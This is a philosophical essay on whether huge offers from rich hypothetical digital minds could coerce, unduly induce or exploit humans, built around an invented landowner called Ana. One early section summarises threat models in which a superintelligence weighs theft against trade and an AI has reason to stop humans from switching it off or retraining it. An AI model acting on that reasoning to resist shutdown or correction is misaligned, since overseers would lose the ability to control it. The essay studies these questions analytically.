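# Irresistible offers, undue inducement and exploitation in bargains between humans and much richer digital minds

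## What might a rich digital mind offer a human, and why could generosity be a problem?

A digital mind runs on computer hardware instead of a biological brain. It could be an AI system designed from scratch or a detailed emulation of a human brain. Nobody has shown that any existing program has experiences or interests of its own, and philosophers disagree about whether one ever could. The questions here start from the assumption that some future digital minds have interests and can own things and trade. Some of them might then become far richer than any human and want something that a particular human has.

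A buyer that rich could offer a price that almost nobody would turn down. Moral philosophers, lawyers and medical ethicists have long worried about very attractive offers. Some think such an offer can pressure a person much as a threat does, or cloud their judgement. Others think a buyer can take unfair advantage of a seller even while making the seller better off. They developed these ideas for bargains between humans, such as payments to volunteers in medical research, where the gap in wealth is tiny by comparison.

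### Why some digital minds could be rich and others poor

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) describe several ways digital minds would differ economically from humans, the most basic being that they can be copied. A human worker takes about two decades to raise and educate, while a second copy of a digital worker takes only the hardware to run it on. If each new machine earns enough to pay for itself, the number of digital minds can grow exponentially until something else runs short.

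Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that humanlike digital minds could also think at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than human neurons fire. Digital minds could also have low living costs, because they would not need food, housing or medicine. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a case in which the energy that keeps one human alive for a month would run ten digital minds for a year.

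Shulman and Bostrom are mostly concerned with welfare and do not predict that digital minds will make great fortunes, but it is easy to see how one could. A mind that does a year's skilled work in a day, runs a thousand copies of itself that pool their earnings, and spends almost nothing on living can save and reinvest nearly all of its income.

Copying digital workers also drives down wages. If anyone can copy a competent digital worker, and people keep making copies until one more earns only what its hardware and electricity cost, pay for that kind of work falls towards what Shulman and Bostrom call machine subsistence. That may be too little to support a human or an older, less efficient digital mind. Natural resources become the limiting factor, so most of the gains should go to whoever owns land, energy and minerals. There could therefore be billions of digital minds that earn only their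 running costs, alongside a few with enormous fortunes. An ordinary plot of land could also become extremely valuable to someone.

Being rich is different from being what Shulman and Bostrom call a *super-beneficiary*, a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They prefer the term to "utility monster", the philosopher Robert Nozick's name for a creature that gets enormously more out of any sacrifice than others lose by it. A digital mind might be a super-beneficiary because it runs so fast that a dollar of computing buys it years of experienced life, or because its designers gave it very intense pleasures or wants that are very easy to satisfy. Such a mind may still be poor, and a rich digital mind may enjoy a dollar no more than a human does. Shulman and Bostrom go on to ask how to divide resources between super-beneficiaries and humans, which raises the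 question of how much others ought to give these minds, whereas a rich mind can buy things with the money it already has.

### Why would it pay instead of taking?

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that an AI system far stronger than humanity could still have reason to buy things from humans. Much writing on AI safety assumes the opposite, and Thompson accepts most of the premises behind that view. He considers an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that gives no weight to human welfare and wants only to make paperclips. To make them it needs zinc, which humans own.

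In the simplest version of the model the ASI moves first, and either trades for the zinc or steals it. If it steals, the humans can do nothing, or they can take the zinc back and punish the ASI, perhaps with a fine, a cap on its electricity and computing power, or the loss of a bond that it had posted. Write E for what the ASI gets from trade, S for what it gets from theft that goes unpunished, and P for what it loses if the humans punish it. Thompson assumes that

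S > E > −P

so the ASI would most like to steal and get away with it, but would rather trade than steal and suffer the penalty. Everything then turns on the humans. Let H be the harm they suffer if they let a theft go, and C the cost to them of responding. If C is smaller than H, they will respond. The ASI can work this out in advance, so it trades. If C is larger than H, the humans are better off swallowing the loss, their threat of punishment is not credible, and the ASI steals.

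Thompson then considers what happens when humans cannot impose sanctions. If several ASIs compete, people can leave one that takes too much, and it loses whatever they would have produced. If a single ASI rules and nobody can leave, a patient one still does best by taking only part of what people make, so that they have reason to make more. A settled autocrat likewise taxes subjects whom a passing bandit would rob of everything. Even an ASI with no long-term stake in humanity cannot steal what does not exist yet, so if people threaten to produce only enough to live on, it has to pay in advance for anything more. On this analysis, the worst outcome occurs only if humans cannot impose credible sanctions, they cannot leave, and the ASI is short-sighted.

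The later steps are less reassuring for a landowner than for a worker. Each depends on the ASI wanting people's *future output*, which it loses if it treats them too badly. Land already exists, and a buyer may value it for reasons unrelated to the people living on it. A patient ASI could look after its human producers and still seize one family's plot, unless the seizure frightened others into leaving or working less. So a digital mind that pays for land is most likely one that the law can be enforced against, or one that thinks stealing is wrong (a motive Thompson sets aside to test the harder case). His argument also covers only whether the stronger party trades, not whether the terms will be fair.

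Deterrence works better on a party that has something to lose. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein base a legal proposal on this idea in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They model humans and a capable AI system with its own goals as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would prefer peace to mutual attack. Humans can switch the system off or retrain it, so it has reason to stop them. Humans have reason to fear that it will, so both sides have a motive to strike first.

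Salib and Goldstein's remedy is to give such systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue those who wrong them. An AI system that can sell its work and keep the proceeds gains from each trade and can expect to gain from later ones, and it would lose those future gains if it attacked. The rights depend on one another, because a human's promise to pay is worth little to a system that cannot sue, and payment is worth little if anyone may confiscate it. Their case rests on human safety and does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious. But these rights would also give AI systems a lawful way to grow rich and buy whatever humans are willing to sell.

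### Where things stand

At present the law does not seem to allow such a buyer. In JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a practising lawyer writes that no legal system recognises an AI agent as a person. It should follow that an AI agent cannot own property or make a contract in its own name, and that some developer, company or platform must be the real party to any deal it strikes. The article is an opinion piece that does not review the statutes country by country, so it is reasonable evidence about the general position but weaker evidence that there are no exceptions.

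The same lawyer recalls a possible way around this. In *Rights, Persons, and Organizations* (1986), the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a company that replaces its staff with machines, hands its decisions to computers and buys back its own shares until nobody owns it. He argued that nothing in corporate law prevented this. A digital mind running such a company could control a fortune without legally owning any of it.

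Today's offers are much more modest. RentAHuman, a website that the software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched in early 2026, invites AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) to hire people for jobs that need a body. The poster sets the task, the budget and the proof required, then picks a person or lets an agent pick one. The payment stays in escrow until the poster approves the work. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* lists $100 for holding up a sign in a crowded place and $5 for photographs of things that an AI might find interesting.

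Its user figures deserve little trust, because they all come from the platform and a profile need not belong to someone looking for work. Liteplo claimed 10,000 users within 48 hours of the launch. According to The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*, the site soon claimed more than 81,000 human workers, against only about 80 active AI agents. The home page has since advertised more than 787,000 profiles.

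Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026) relays an investigation by the German newspaper *Die Zeit*, in which a researcher downloaded the site's unprotected data in February. It reports that more than 400,000 of the 500,000 profiles were duplicates and that every profile showed zero bookings. Artificial Studio is a second-hand source and sells AI tools itself, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Zero bookings also wouldn't prove that nobody had done a job, because people can also apply for advertised tasks, known as bounties, without a direct booking. But the general picture fits the experience of a reporter for the magazine WIRED. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, he put himself up for hire at only $5 an hour and had made no money after two days.

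The JURIST lawyer says an agent usually works for the company or developer that connected it to the site, and spends their money. In many cases an agent may hardly be involved. Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* reports that humans often appeared to be setting up the tasks themselves.

Two counts give a rough idea of how many of the listings come from AIs. In the February data behind *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), 99 of 303 bounties, or 32.7%, were posted through interfaces meant for software. This measures AI activity only loosely, since a person can write a script that posts through the same interfaces. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 tasks from a May 31 snapshot, nearly all of them on RentAHuman. Accounts labeled "human" had posted 676 of the tasks, and accounts labeled as agents or bots had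 posted only 72, under 20 display names, but nobody has verified the labels.

The payment methods are further evidence that, for now, the money belongs to people and companies that spend it through software. The JURIST lawyer found that the site settled its accounts through ordinary cards and bank transfers, which normally require an account in the name of a person or a company. Early reports described payment in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value tracks ordinary money. A program can control a cryptocurrency wallet by holding its keys, but that does not make the program the legal owner of what is in it.

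What a buyer asks for can matter more than what it pays, both at these prices and in much larger offers. YeckehZaare found that 241 of the 779 tasks required workers to prove who they were, and 151 called for work, availability or evidence on separate occasions.

### Ana and the buyer

Suppose a woman called Ana has $100,000 in savings and a house she would not sell for less than $400,000. Economists call that $400,000 her *reservation price*. A digital mind wants the plot under the house. The plot is worth $10 billion to it, so it would pay no more than that. It offers Ana $50 million. It tells her the truth about what it wants and makes no threats, and if she refuses, it will leave her living in her house as before.

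The offer is 125 times her reservation price and 500 times her savings. If she accepts, she gains $49.6 million by her own valuation and the buyer gains $9.95 billion by its own. The buyer would be paying 0.5% of what the plot is worth to it. It could offer twenty times as much, $1 billion, and still keep 90% of that worth as profit.

A house is fairly easy to give up because Ana can buy another one. In two variants, the buyer offers the same $50 million for something she could not replace. In the first, it wants her to vote as it directs in every election for the rest of her life, which would also affect other citizens who had no part in the bargain. In the second, it wants to make an irreversible change to her mind, such as removing a conviction or adding a loyalty. If she later said she was delighted with that deal, she would be judging it with the altered mind.

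In a hardship variant, the buyer again wants the plot, but Ana's child needs a treatment that costs $2 million. The buyer did not cause the illness. Ana could raise $500,000 by using her savings and selling the house for $400,000. Apart from the buyer's offer, she has no way to get the remaining $1.5 million. The $50 million offer is identical to the one in the original case, but if Ana refuses it now, her child will go untreated.

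### Offers, threats and consent

An *offer* is a proposal to make someone better off than some baseline if they comply. A *threat* is a proposal to make them worse off than the baseline if they do not. The baseline is often what would have happened without the proposal, although some philosophers think it should be what the person has a right to expect. "Sell me the house and I will pay you $50 million" is an offer, while "Sell me the house or I will close the only road to it" is a threat.

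*Coercion* is usually understood as getting someone to do something by a threat that leaves them no reasonable alternative. Philosophers dispute whether an offer can ever be coercive. *Voluntariness* is the quality that lets a choice count as the person's own and bind them. On some accounts, a choice is voluntary as long as nobody has forced or deceived the chooser. On others, the chooser must also have had an acceptable alternative. In the hardship variant, Ana's choice could be voluntary on the first kind of account but not on the second.

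An *undue inducement* is an offer so attractive that it distorts a person's judgement and leads them to accept what they would refuse with a clear head. Someone could make this complaint if Ana were so dazzled by the $50 million that she never properly asked what the change to her mind involved. *Exploitation* means taking unfair advantage of someone, which can happen even when both sides gain and consent. Here the complaint would be that Ana got about half a percent of the total gain from the sale, even though the buyer badly wanted what she was selling.

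These last two complaints have opposite remedies. If $50 million is an undue inducement, the natural remedy is to offer less, whereas if it is exploitative, the natural remedy is to offer more, which would make the offer even harder to think clearly about.

The charge that the offer makes Ana less free has a more basic difficulty, which is that the offer only adds to her options. She can still stay in her house or sell it to somebody else for whatever it would fetch, and now she can also sell it for $50 million. In the hardship variant, the new option is the only one that pays for her child's treatment, so it seems perverse to count it against her freedom. A person who gains an option and loses none ought to be at least as free as she was before, and anyone who thinks Ana is less free has to explain why.

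## Can an offer coerce, or do only threats coerce?

One explanation would be that the buyer's proposal contains a threat, although it sounds like an offer. Whether it does depends on the baseline against which the proposal is compared, and philosophers have argued about the right baseline since Robert Nozick published "Coercion" in 1969.

### Nozick and the drowning swimmer

Nozick wanted to state exactly when one person coerces another into not doing something. He took over a definition from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré and added to it as he found counterexamples. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout on the essay, lists the conditions he arrived at. Applied to the threat to close the only road to Ana's house, they mean that the buyer coerces her into not keeping the house if:

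1. it threatens to close the road if she keeps the house, and knows that it is making a threat;
2. the closure would make keeping the house a substantially less attractive choice;
3. the buyer chose this consequence partly for that reason;
4. Ana does not keep the house;
5. part of her reason is to avoid the closure or make it less likely;
6. she knows that the buyer has made the threat;
7. she would be worse off with the house and no road than if she gave in.

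These conditions exclude some cases that look like coercion. "If you say another word, I'll turn my hearing aid off" may silence a speaker, but it doesn't coerce him, because talking to someone who can't hear him would leave him no worse off than keeping quiet. Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* explains that, on most theories, a robber also does not coerce a victim who thinks the gun is fake and hands over the money out of pity.

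The list doesn't help without a baseline for deciding what counts as a threat. Nozick's baseline was the normal and expected course of events. "Expected" can mean what usually happens or what morality requires, and he used it in both senses.

His example of a drowning man shows how much depends on the choice. A swimmer whose boat has capsized is close to exhaustion in the middle of a large lake that few people visit. Another boat arrives, and its owner will take him aboard only if he promises to pay $10,000 within three days. If the swimmer refuses, he drowns. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg (1986), in *Harm to Self*, compared that outcome with several others:

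| Baseline | What happens to the swimmer on that baseline | Verdict on the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The boat never appears | He drowns anyway | Offer |
| Everything is as it is, except that the owner does not withhold rescue | He lives | Threat |
| The owner does what people generally do on finding someone drowning | He lives | Threat |
| The owner does what morality requires | He lives | Threat |

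Feinberg thinks the right comparison is with what people generally do when they find someone drowning, because the swimmer has good reason to expect that. On a lake where most boats belonged to pirates, the swimmer would have no such reason, and a boatman who wanted only $10,000 to rescue him would be making an offer. Under the moral baseline, which compares the proposal with what the boatman ought to do, it would be a threat on any lake.

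Nozick's other well-known case is a slave owner who beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave has done. One day he says that he will skip the next beating if the slave does some disagreeable job. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, since the owner should not be beating the man at all, or owning him. When the two baselines conflict, Nozick used the one the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the moral baseline, under which he is not beaten, so the owner's proposal counts as a threat.

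The rule can also select the usual course of events. Suppose a dealer who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 now demands an unpleasant favour as well. Morality may require the dealer not to sell drugs at all, but the addict would rather have the usual $20 deal, so Nozick counts the new demand as a threat.

Harry Frankfurt pointed out a difficulty with using a person's past conduct as the baseline. A shopkeeper who raises his prices treats his customers worse than he normally does, but he is hardly threatening them. In *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981), David Zimmerman replied that the baseline can be what the customers could do for themselves if the shopkeeper had made no proposal. If they can buy the same thing for less elsewhere, the higher price is just unattractive.

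### Wertheimer's moral baseline

The political philosopher Alan Wertheimer gave the moral baseline a larger role. According to *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a handout from the same course, he thought that different baselines suit different purposes, and that how a proposal feels to the recipient can also matter. But to decide whether coercion invalidates someone's consent, he used a moral test, which the philosopher Jeffrey Gauthier discusses in *Just Bargains*. Under this test, A coerces B only if B has no reasonable choice but to accept A's proposal and A proposes to violate B's rights, or fail in an obligation to B, if B refuses.

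A lifeguard who demands a large payment before rescuing a swimmer meets both conditions, because the swimmer has a right to be rescued by the lifeguard. A prosecutor who offers to drop a serious charge if the defendant pleads guilty to a lesser one does not meet both. The defendant may have no better choice, but he has no right to have the serious charge dropped for nothing.

The lecherous millionaire is the hardest case for every theory of coercive offers. A poor woman's child will die without expensive surgery, and a rich man who did not cause the illness offers to pay for it if she becomes his mistress for a time. Wertheimer thinks the man behaves badly but does not coerce her, because he has no duty to pay for the surgery and so would not violate her rights by refusing.

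Wertheimer argues that having no acceptable alternative isn't enough for coercion. He imagines a surgeon who tells a patient with gangrene that she will die unless her leg is amputated. The patient has no more choice than the mother has, yet nobody thinks her consent is invalid.

A common objection to Wertheimer's view is that it gets the explanation backwards. People usually think an act is wrong partly because it is coercive, but on his view we have to know that a proposal is wrongful before we can call it coercive. Zimmerman complains that this would make the old argument about whether capitalism coerces workers pointless, because both sides would first have to settle whether capitalism is just, and by then nobody would care whether it is also coercive. It also seems natural to say that a police officer coerces a gunman by shouting "Drop the gun or I'll shoot", although the officer is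 within her rights.

Wertheimer's defenders can accept that the word "coerce" has this wider use. They want to know when pressure cancels consent, and legitimate pressure often does not. Kiener notes that many of their opponents admit they cannot explain this without making a value judgement themselves.

Gauthier's objection is harder to answer. He ranks the outcomes as the patient and the mother would. The patient would most like to live and keep both legs, but her illness rules that out. The mother would most like to get her child the surgery without sleeping with anyone, and the only obstacle is that surgery costs money and the state will not pay. If she had a right to health care for her child, she would not need the millionaire. Wertheimer's verdict assumes that she has no such right. A defender could reply that even if she does, it is the state, not the millionaire, that owes her the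 surgery. But that is also a claim about who owes what to whom, and it would be much less convincing if the millionaire had got rich by avoiding the taxes that should have paid for the surgery.

### Zimmerman's account without rights

Zimmerman tries to explain coercion without relying on any view about rights. He asks whether people would want to move from their situation before the proposal to the one in which they have to respond to it. If they would, the proposal is an offer, and if they would strongly prefer not to, it is a threat. A robber's proposal is a threat because his victim would strongly prefer not to have to choose between his money and his life.

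Coercion also requires a large enough gap between the results of complying and refusing. If A is the act demanded, T the threatened consequence and u the value of an outcome to the person, then

u(A and not-T) − u(not-A and T) ≥ n

where n is a threshold that Zimmerman thinks nobody can fix precisely. He is unsure, for example, whether "Your $199 or I'll throw ink on your $200 white blazer" would coerce anyone.

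By this test the slave owner is making an offer, because the slave would rather have a way to avoid the beating than have none. Zimmerman still thinks the offer is coercive, because the slave would much prefer a different, feasible starting point and the owner is keeping him from it.

Zimmerman illustrates the idea with two factory owners on an island. The first kidnaps a man from the mainland, where he could have had a much better job, and leaves him on the island's beach. The next day the kidnapper offers him terrible work as an alternative to starving. The second owner finds the man before the kidnapper returns and offers him work that is just as bad. Zimmerman thinks both owners exploit the man, but only the kidnapper coerces him.

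By the same reasoning, a rescuer who demands a swimmer's life savings coerces him if the rescuer secretly took the life jacket from the boat beforehand. Zimmerman is also inclined to say that someone who buys up all the penicillin and charges an outrageous price coerces a sick customer. If an accident had destroyed everyone else's supply, the same seller charging the same price would only be exploiting the customer.

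An encyclopedia entry also called *Coercive Wage Offers* reports an objection by Lawrence Alexander. Capitalists could give all their capital to their workers, who would much prefer that. By keeping it, capitalists "prevent" workers from having a better starting point, so nearly every wage offer would be coercive. The same reasoning would apply to Ana, because the buyer could give her $50 million and let her keep the house, but chooses not to.

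Zimmerman's account does contain a reply, because it distinguishes preventing someone from having something from not giving it to them. The cost of providing the better situation counts against its having been feasible if the offerer merely hasn't provided it, but not if the offerer has actively kept the person out of it. So a slave owner can't argue that freeing his slave would be too expensive, but the buyer can point out that $50 million is a lot to give away.

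It is hard to separate preventing from not giving without deciding who is entitled to what. Zimmerman discusses two cases that an editor suggested to him. In one, a thief takes a car that a man needs for his living and offers to return it if the man does an unpleasant task. In the other, the man had stolen the car himself years earlier, and its rightful owner takes it back and makes him the same offer. The thief and the rightful owner physically do the same thing. Zimmerman thinks the thief's offer is clearly coercive but is not sure about the rightful owner's, and he suggests that we may have to give up some intuitions to keep the theory. A simpler explanation for his doubt is that whether the offer is coercive depends partly on who has a right to the car.

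### Feinberg's coercive offers

Feinberg thinks an offer can coerce whether or not the person making it caused the trouble. To the mother, the millionaire's offer means "Sleep with me or your child dies", and she is as trapped as if a gunman had said it. Feinberg compares her to a train on a line that leads only to a dead end. The millionaire builds a new piece of track, which adds a destination without removing any. She has more freedom overall, but he has still forced her down the new line. Feinberg calls this a "freedom-enhancing coercive offer" and sees no contradiction in it.

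Feinberg thinks an offer can coerce even though it adds an option, but he does not think every successful offer coerces. He treats an offer as fully coercive only when the choice is between evils. The mother's choice is of this kind, and one of her two evils is intolerable. If one alternative is good and the other is terrible, he calls the offer "impure". If both are good, the offer in his view does not coerce at all, however much better one is than the other. In one of his examples, a man is fairly happy with his job in New York, and a company in Houston offers him $2,000 more than his present salary, then another $1,000, and he accepts. In another, a team offers a college athlete several million dollars to leave before finishing his degree.

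A surgeon who proposes an amputation poses a problem for this view, because the patient also chooses between two evils. Feinberg could answer that a coercer wants to make someone serve his own purposes, whereas the surgeon is trying to help. But then coercion depends on the proposer's purpose as well as on how the choice looks to the person making it.

An offer that is harder to refuse is not always more coercive. Feinberg quotes a story by Alan Fuchs in which four millionaires in turn offer a mother the money for her child's operation. The first wants her as his mistress, the second wants her to undress, the third wants a kiss and the last wants her to pour him a glass of brandy. Each offer is harder to refuse than the one before, because she gets the same benefit and gives up less. But she gives up almost nothing by pouring the brandy, so Fuchs concludes that her consent to the last offer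 is almost fully voluntary, and Feinberg agrees.

Ana's original case resembles the athlete's. She has a home and savings and will keep them if she refuses, so the $50 million is an enticement. In the hardship variant, selling the house for $50 million would still be good for her, but refusing would leave her child untreated. Feinberg would call this offer impurely coercive, because she is under great pressure to do something she would gladly have done without it. If the buyer would pay for the treatment only if she had one of her deepest convictions removed, she would have to choose between two evils, and the offer would be coercive in Feinberg's full sense.

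Even then, calling an offer coercive has limited consequences. Feinberg holds that the mother's consent to the millionaire is valid enough to protect him from a charge of rape, although consent given to a gunman is not. *Coercion and coercive offers* explains that both Feinberg and Wertheimer think consent can be good enough for a criminal defence without being good enough to make a contract binding.

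### What does the buyer owe Ana?

If digital minds owe Ana nothing, the offer of $50 million is a plain offer. If she refuses, she is no worse off than she was before, or than she has a right to be. Raising the offer to $1 billion would mean she gives up much more by refusing, but it would not become a threat on any of these accounts.

Suppose instead that digital minds owe every human $5 million unconditionally, and that this buyer is responsible for paying Ana's share. It says it will pay her $50 million if she sells and nothing if she does not. It already owes her $5 million of that, so she is getting $45 million for the house. The proposal contains a threat, because the buyer will withhold the $5 million it owes her if she refuses.

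The philosopher Hillel Steiner calls a proposal that combines a threat and an offer a *throffer*. The road case would be a throffer if the buyer promised $50 million for the house and also said it would close the road if Ana refused. The entry *Coercive Wage Offers* notes that theorists have suggested a throffer's coerciveness depends mainly on the strength of the threat, so a throffer does not prove that an offer alone can coerce.

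Feinberg doubts that a single proposal can be a true mixture of threat and offer. If a parent has already promised a child $5, then "No $5 unless you clean your room" is a threat, and promising to pay if the child cleans it offers nothing new. He could describe Ana's case as two proposals, a threat about the first $5 million and an offer of the other $45 million, but the case would still include a threat.

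The threat may not affect Ana's decision, however. She would sell for anything above $400,000, so she would take $45 million without a threat. Under Nozick's conditions, the buyer then threatens her without coercing her, because avoiding the threatened loss need not be part of her reason for selling.

Now let the buyer offer only $5.2 million in total. That is $200,000 for the house on top of the debt, and if the buyer were going to pay the debt regardless, Ana would refuse. But if refusing means getting nothing, she has to choose between $5.2 million and a house that is worth $400,000 to her. She sells, and ends up $200,000 worse off than if she had kept the house and received her $5 million. The threat changes her decision whenever the total payment is between $400,000 and $5.4 million. *A smaller payment can therefore coerce her where $50 million would not.*

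Whether she has a reasonable alternative also matters. If she could keep the house, sue the buyer and quickly collect her $5 million, Wertheimer's first condition would not be met even at the lower price. Kiener similarly argues that a threat to break someone's windows may not invalidate consent if the victim can claim compensation afterwards. She has much less protection if no court will enforce the debt.

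The theories give different results if digital minds owe the $5 million but have never paid it to anyone. Ana then has no reason to expect the money, so on Feinberg's baseline she loses nothing by refusing, and the proposal is only an offer. On the moral baseline, the proposal still contains a threat.

Zimmerman discusses a similar case from the philosopher Daniel Lyons, in which a man has owed money for so long that his creditor has given up hope of repayment. The debtor now says he will repay it if the creditor does a disagreeable task. Lyons thinks this is coercive because the creditor has a right to the money. Zimmerman agrees that it is coercive, but says this is because the debtor prevents the creditor from being in a better position. But the debtor only keeps money in his own pocket, as does any rich person who declines to make a gift. The debt seems to be the only reason to say that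 the debtor prevents the creditor from being better off, while the rich person merely doesn't give.

The same problem arises if digital minds owe no general payment but have cost Ana her job. If the buyer had bought her employer and closed it so that she would need to sell, Zimmerman would have good grounds for calling the later offer coercive. More likely, no single digital mind took her job, and perhaps thousands of them offered to do the work for less than she could live on. She would still be unemployed if this buyer had played no part in that competition, but she would still have her old salary if no digital minds had competed.

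Zimmerman faces this difficulty with wages in a competitive market, where one employer's withdrawal changes nothing because all the others pay the same. The offers look coercive only when compared with a world without the whole practice. Others, including Ann Cudd, put more weight on the structure of an economy than on any one employer's conduct, according to the entry *Coercive Wage Offers*. That makes it easier to argue that Ana was coerced, but harder to argue that this buyer coerced her.

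Competing with someone can prevent them from having a job in one sense, but perhaps not in the sense that matters for coercion. If a human baker opens a better shop and puts an older one out of business, few people would say that he coerces its owner when he later offers to buy her oven. To treat digital minds differently, we would have to argue that their competition was unfair, or that those who gain so much from replacing human workers owe them compensation. If they owe Ana compensation and will pay it only if she sells, her case has the same structure as the $5 million case. If they owe her nothing, the buyer has made an offer to someone who was already in a bad position.

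A prior debt would change the hardship variant most. With $5 million of her own, Ana could pay $2 million for her child's treatment and keep the house and her savings, and the buyer's $50 million would be a plain offer again. If the buyer owes her the $5 million and withholds it until she sells, the buyer still did not cause the illness, but it is part of the reason she cannot pay for the treatment.

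## Can an offer be too good to refuse freely?

Suppose the buyer owes Ana nothing, so its proposal contains no threat. She might still say afterwards that she had no choice, because nobody could refuse $50 million. People often say this about a good job offer and mean it as praise. Whether it could also be a complaint depends on what the speaker means by "could not refuse".

People who say they couldn't refuse an offer usually mean that they had overwhelming reason to accept. Ana would be foolish to keep her house, but she could keep it, and she might well change her mind about selling if she learned that the buyer planned to build something dreadful on the plot. The phrase can also mean that she would have accepted even if she had judged that she should refuse. In that case, learning about the buyer's plans would change her opinion of the sale, but she would still sign.

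The bioethicist Yashar Saghai proposed that an influence leaves someone substantially in control if she could easily refuse when she didn't want to go along with it. *Ethical implications of economic compensation for voluntary medical male circumcision* applies this test to payments for the operation and suggests that an average month's wage might leave a poor man unable to consider his options freely. But even if he badly needs the money, the payment may still pass Saghai's test, since he takes it because he wants it and could turn it down if he stopped wanting it.

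Wilkinson (2015), in *Exploitation in International Paid Surrogacy Arrangements*, points out that a patient can hardly refuse a life-saving operation, but only because it is so good for him. Wilkinson also draws on the philosopher Janet Radcliffe Richards, who thinks people confuse wanting something in itself with wanting a package that contains it. A man who sells a kidney to send his children to school does not want to lose the kidney, but he has decided that it would be worse for them to miss school. Forbidding the sale because he dislikes part of it leaves him with the situation he likes less. If disliking part of a bargain made it involuntary, nobody could voluntarily take a dull job for a good salary.

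### Desires that a person does not want to act on

Harry Frankfurt agreed that a person can act freely on an overwhelming reason, even when that reason is a threat. His *Coercion and moral responsibility* (1973) distinguished coercion from duress. According to a university handout on the essay, someone who hands over his wallet to avoid a beating may be making the most reasonable choice he has. The choice is unpleasant, but it is still his own and he is responsible for it. Frankfurt kept the word "coercion" for cases in which people cannot control the motive they act on. In one of his examples, a man with a pathological terror of bees faces the threat of a bee sting. He may think it more reasonable to endure the sting, and still be unable to stop the terror from determining what he does.

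Frankfurt thought an offer could have the same effect. He imagined a man who prefers fame to obscurity but does not want this preference to move him. The man tries to overcome it and fails, and when someone offers to make him famous, he cannot decline. In Frankfurt's view the offer coerces him, because he acts on a desire that he can't resist and doesn't want to act on. Both conditions are necessary, so the same offer would not coerce a man who found the desire just as irresistible but was content to act on it.

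If Ana likes money and doesn't mind liking it, the $50 million offer does not coerce her, and neither would $1 billion. The offer might coerce her if she had spent years trying not to base her decisions on money and then found herself signing anyway.

More surprisingly, the offer doesn't coerce her when her child is ill. Her desire to save the child may be the strongest she will ever have, and perhaps she could not act against it, but she would not want to be able to.

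Frankfurt's account fits the change to Ana's mind better. If the buyer wanted to remove her conviction that people should never sell their beliefs, she would disapprove of her own wish to take the money. If she couldn't resist that wish, she would be in the same position as the man who cannot decline fame.

It is hard to tell whether someone could not resist a desire or simply did not resist it. Henden and Bærøe (2015), in *Providing free heroin to addicts participating in research*, describe a dispute among ethicists about whether heroin addicts can consent to trials that supply the drug. Some think addicts cannot refuse free heroin, so their consent is not voluntary. Others reply that addicts often stop because of money worries, fear of arrest or the wish to be a good parent, so they must have kept the ability to resist. Henden and Bærøe consider general claims of either kind very hard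 to verify. They also note that in Swiss trials only a third of those offered the choice took part, perhaps because the rest didn't want to keep regular appointments. If many addicts turn down free heroin, we should be slow to believe that a sum of money is literally irresistible.

It is also unclear why the wish not to act on a desire should count for more than the desire itself. The man who cannot decline fame may look down on it only because his parents did. Perhaps he would be better off accepting that he wants it.

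### Offers that are both irresistible and unwelcome

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp brought a similar idea into medical ethics in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). They thought an offer lets one person control another's decision only if it is both irresistible and unwelcome. On their view, the buyer's offer does not control Ana if she is glad of it, however powerful it is, or if she wishes the buyer had never called but can easily refuse.

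In *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*, Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026) use this idea to argue for small payments in medical trials. Their concern is someone who distrusts the researchers and strongly prefers not to take part, but finds the money too hard to decline. They object even if the trial is safe, because the person joins against their own will. They accept some reluctance, but not when people would feel alienated from their decision if they reflected on how they came to make it, an idea taken from the philosopher John Christman. They propose that researchers look for unusual rates of regret and dropout. Until better evidence exists, they would limit incentives to 100 euros on top of expenses and compensation for time.

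Al and colleagues admit that research on how incentives affect voluntariness is lacking, so the 100-euro figure is a cautious guess. Their argument also fails to distinguish people who dislike being in a trial from people who reject their decision to join it. A man who needs 200 euros for his rent may dislike every minute of the trial and still think he was right to join. Radcliffe Richards would say that he wants the trial and the payment as a package. Few people are likely to reject the decision altogether, and a low limit meant to protect them would deny money to many others who are happy to have it.

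The idea of alienation is also controversial. Nelson, Beauchamp and colleagues argue in *The concept of voluntary consent* (2011) that an action is voluntary if the person does it intentionally and substantially free of controlling influences. They reject authenticity as a further requirement, although Beauchamp had helped devise the test that Al and colleagues build on.

Researchers couldn't tell whether Ana freely agreed to have her mind altered by checking whether she later regretted it. If the buyer removed the conviction that made her hesitate, she would have lost her reason for regret. She also couldn't withdraw from an irreversible change. Someone would have to ask her beforehand whether she endorsed her wish for the money.

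In the house example, Ana welcomes the offer in both versions, and most of all when her child is ill. So on Faden and Beauchamp's test, she is clearly free from control when she is most desperate. Anyone who finds that hard to accept will want an account that includes what happens to her if she refuses.

### Choosing for want of an acceptable alternative

The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti, in *The Concept of Voluntariness – A Reply*, argues that people are responsible for the costs of their choices only if they chose voluntarily. On her account, a choice is non-voluntary when someone makes it because they believe they have no acceptable alternative. *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?* (Bornschein 2022) explains that what counts as acceptable does not depend on the person's tastes. Going without food, water or shelter is unacceptable, but someone who thinks every drink except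 champagne is unacceptable still drinks champagne voluntarily.

*The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn 2008) repeats two of Olsaretti's examples. Daisy is free to leave her city, but she stays non-voluntarily because she would die in the desert around it. Wendy lives behind a fence she cannot cross, so she is not free to leave, but she stays voluntarily because she is happy there. A new offer can likewise give Ana more freedom without making her choice voluntary.

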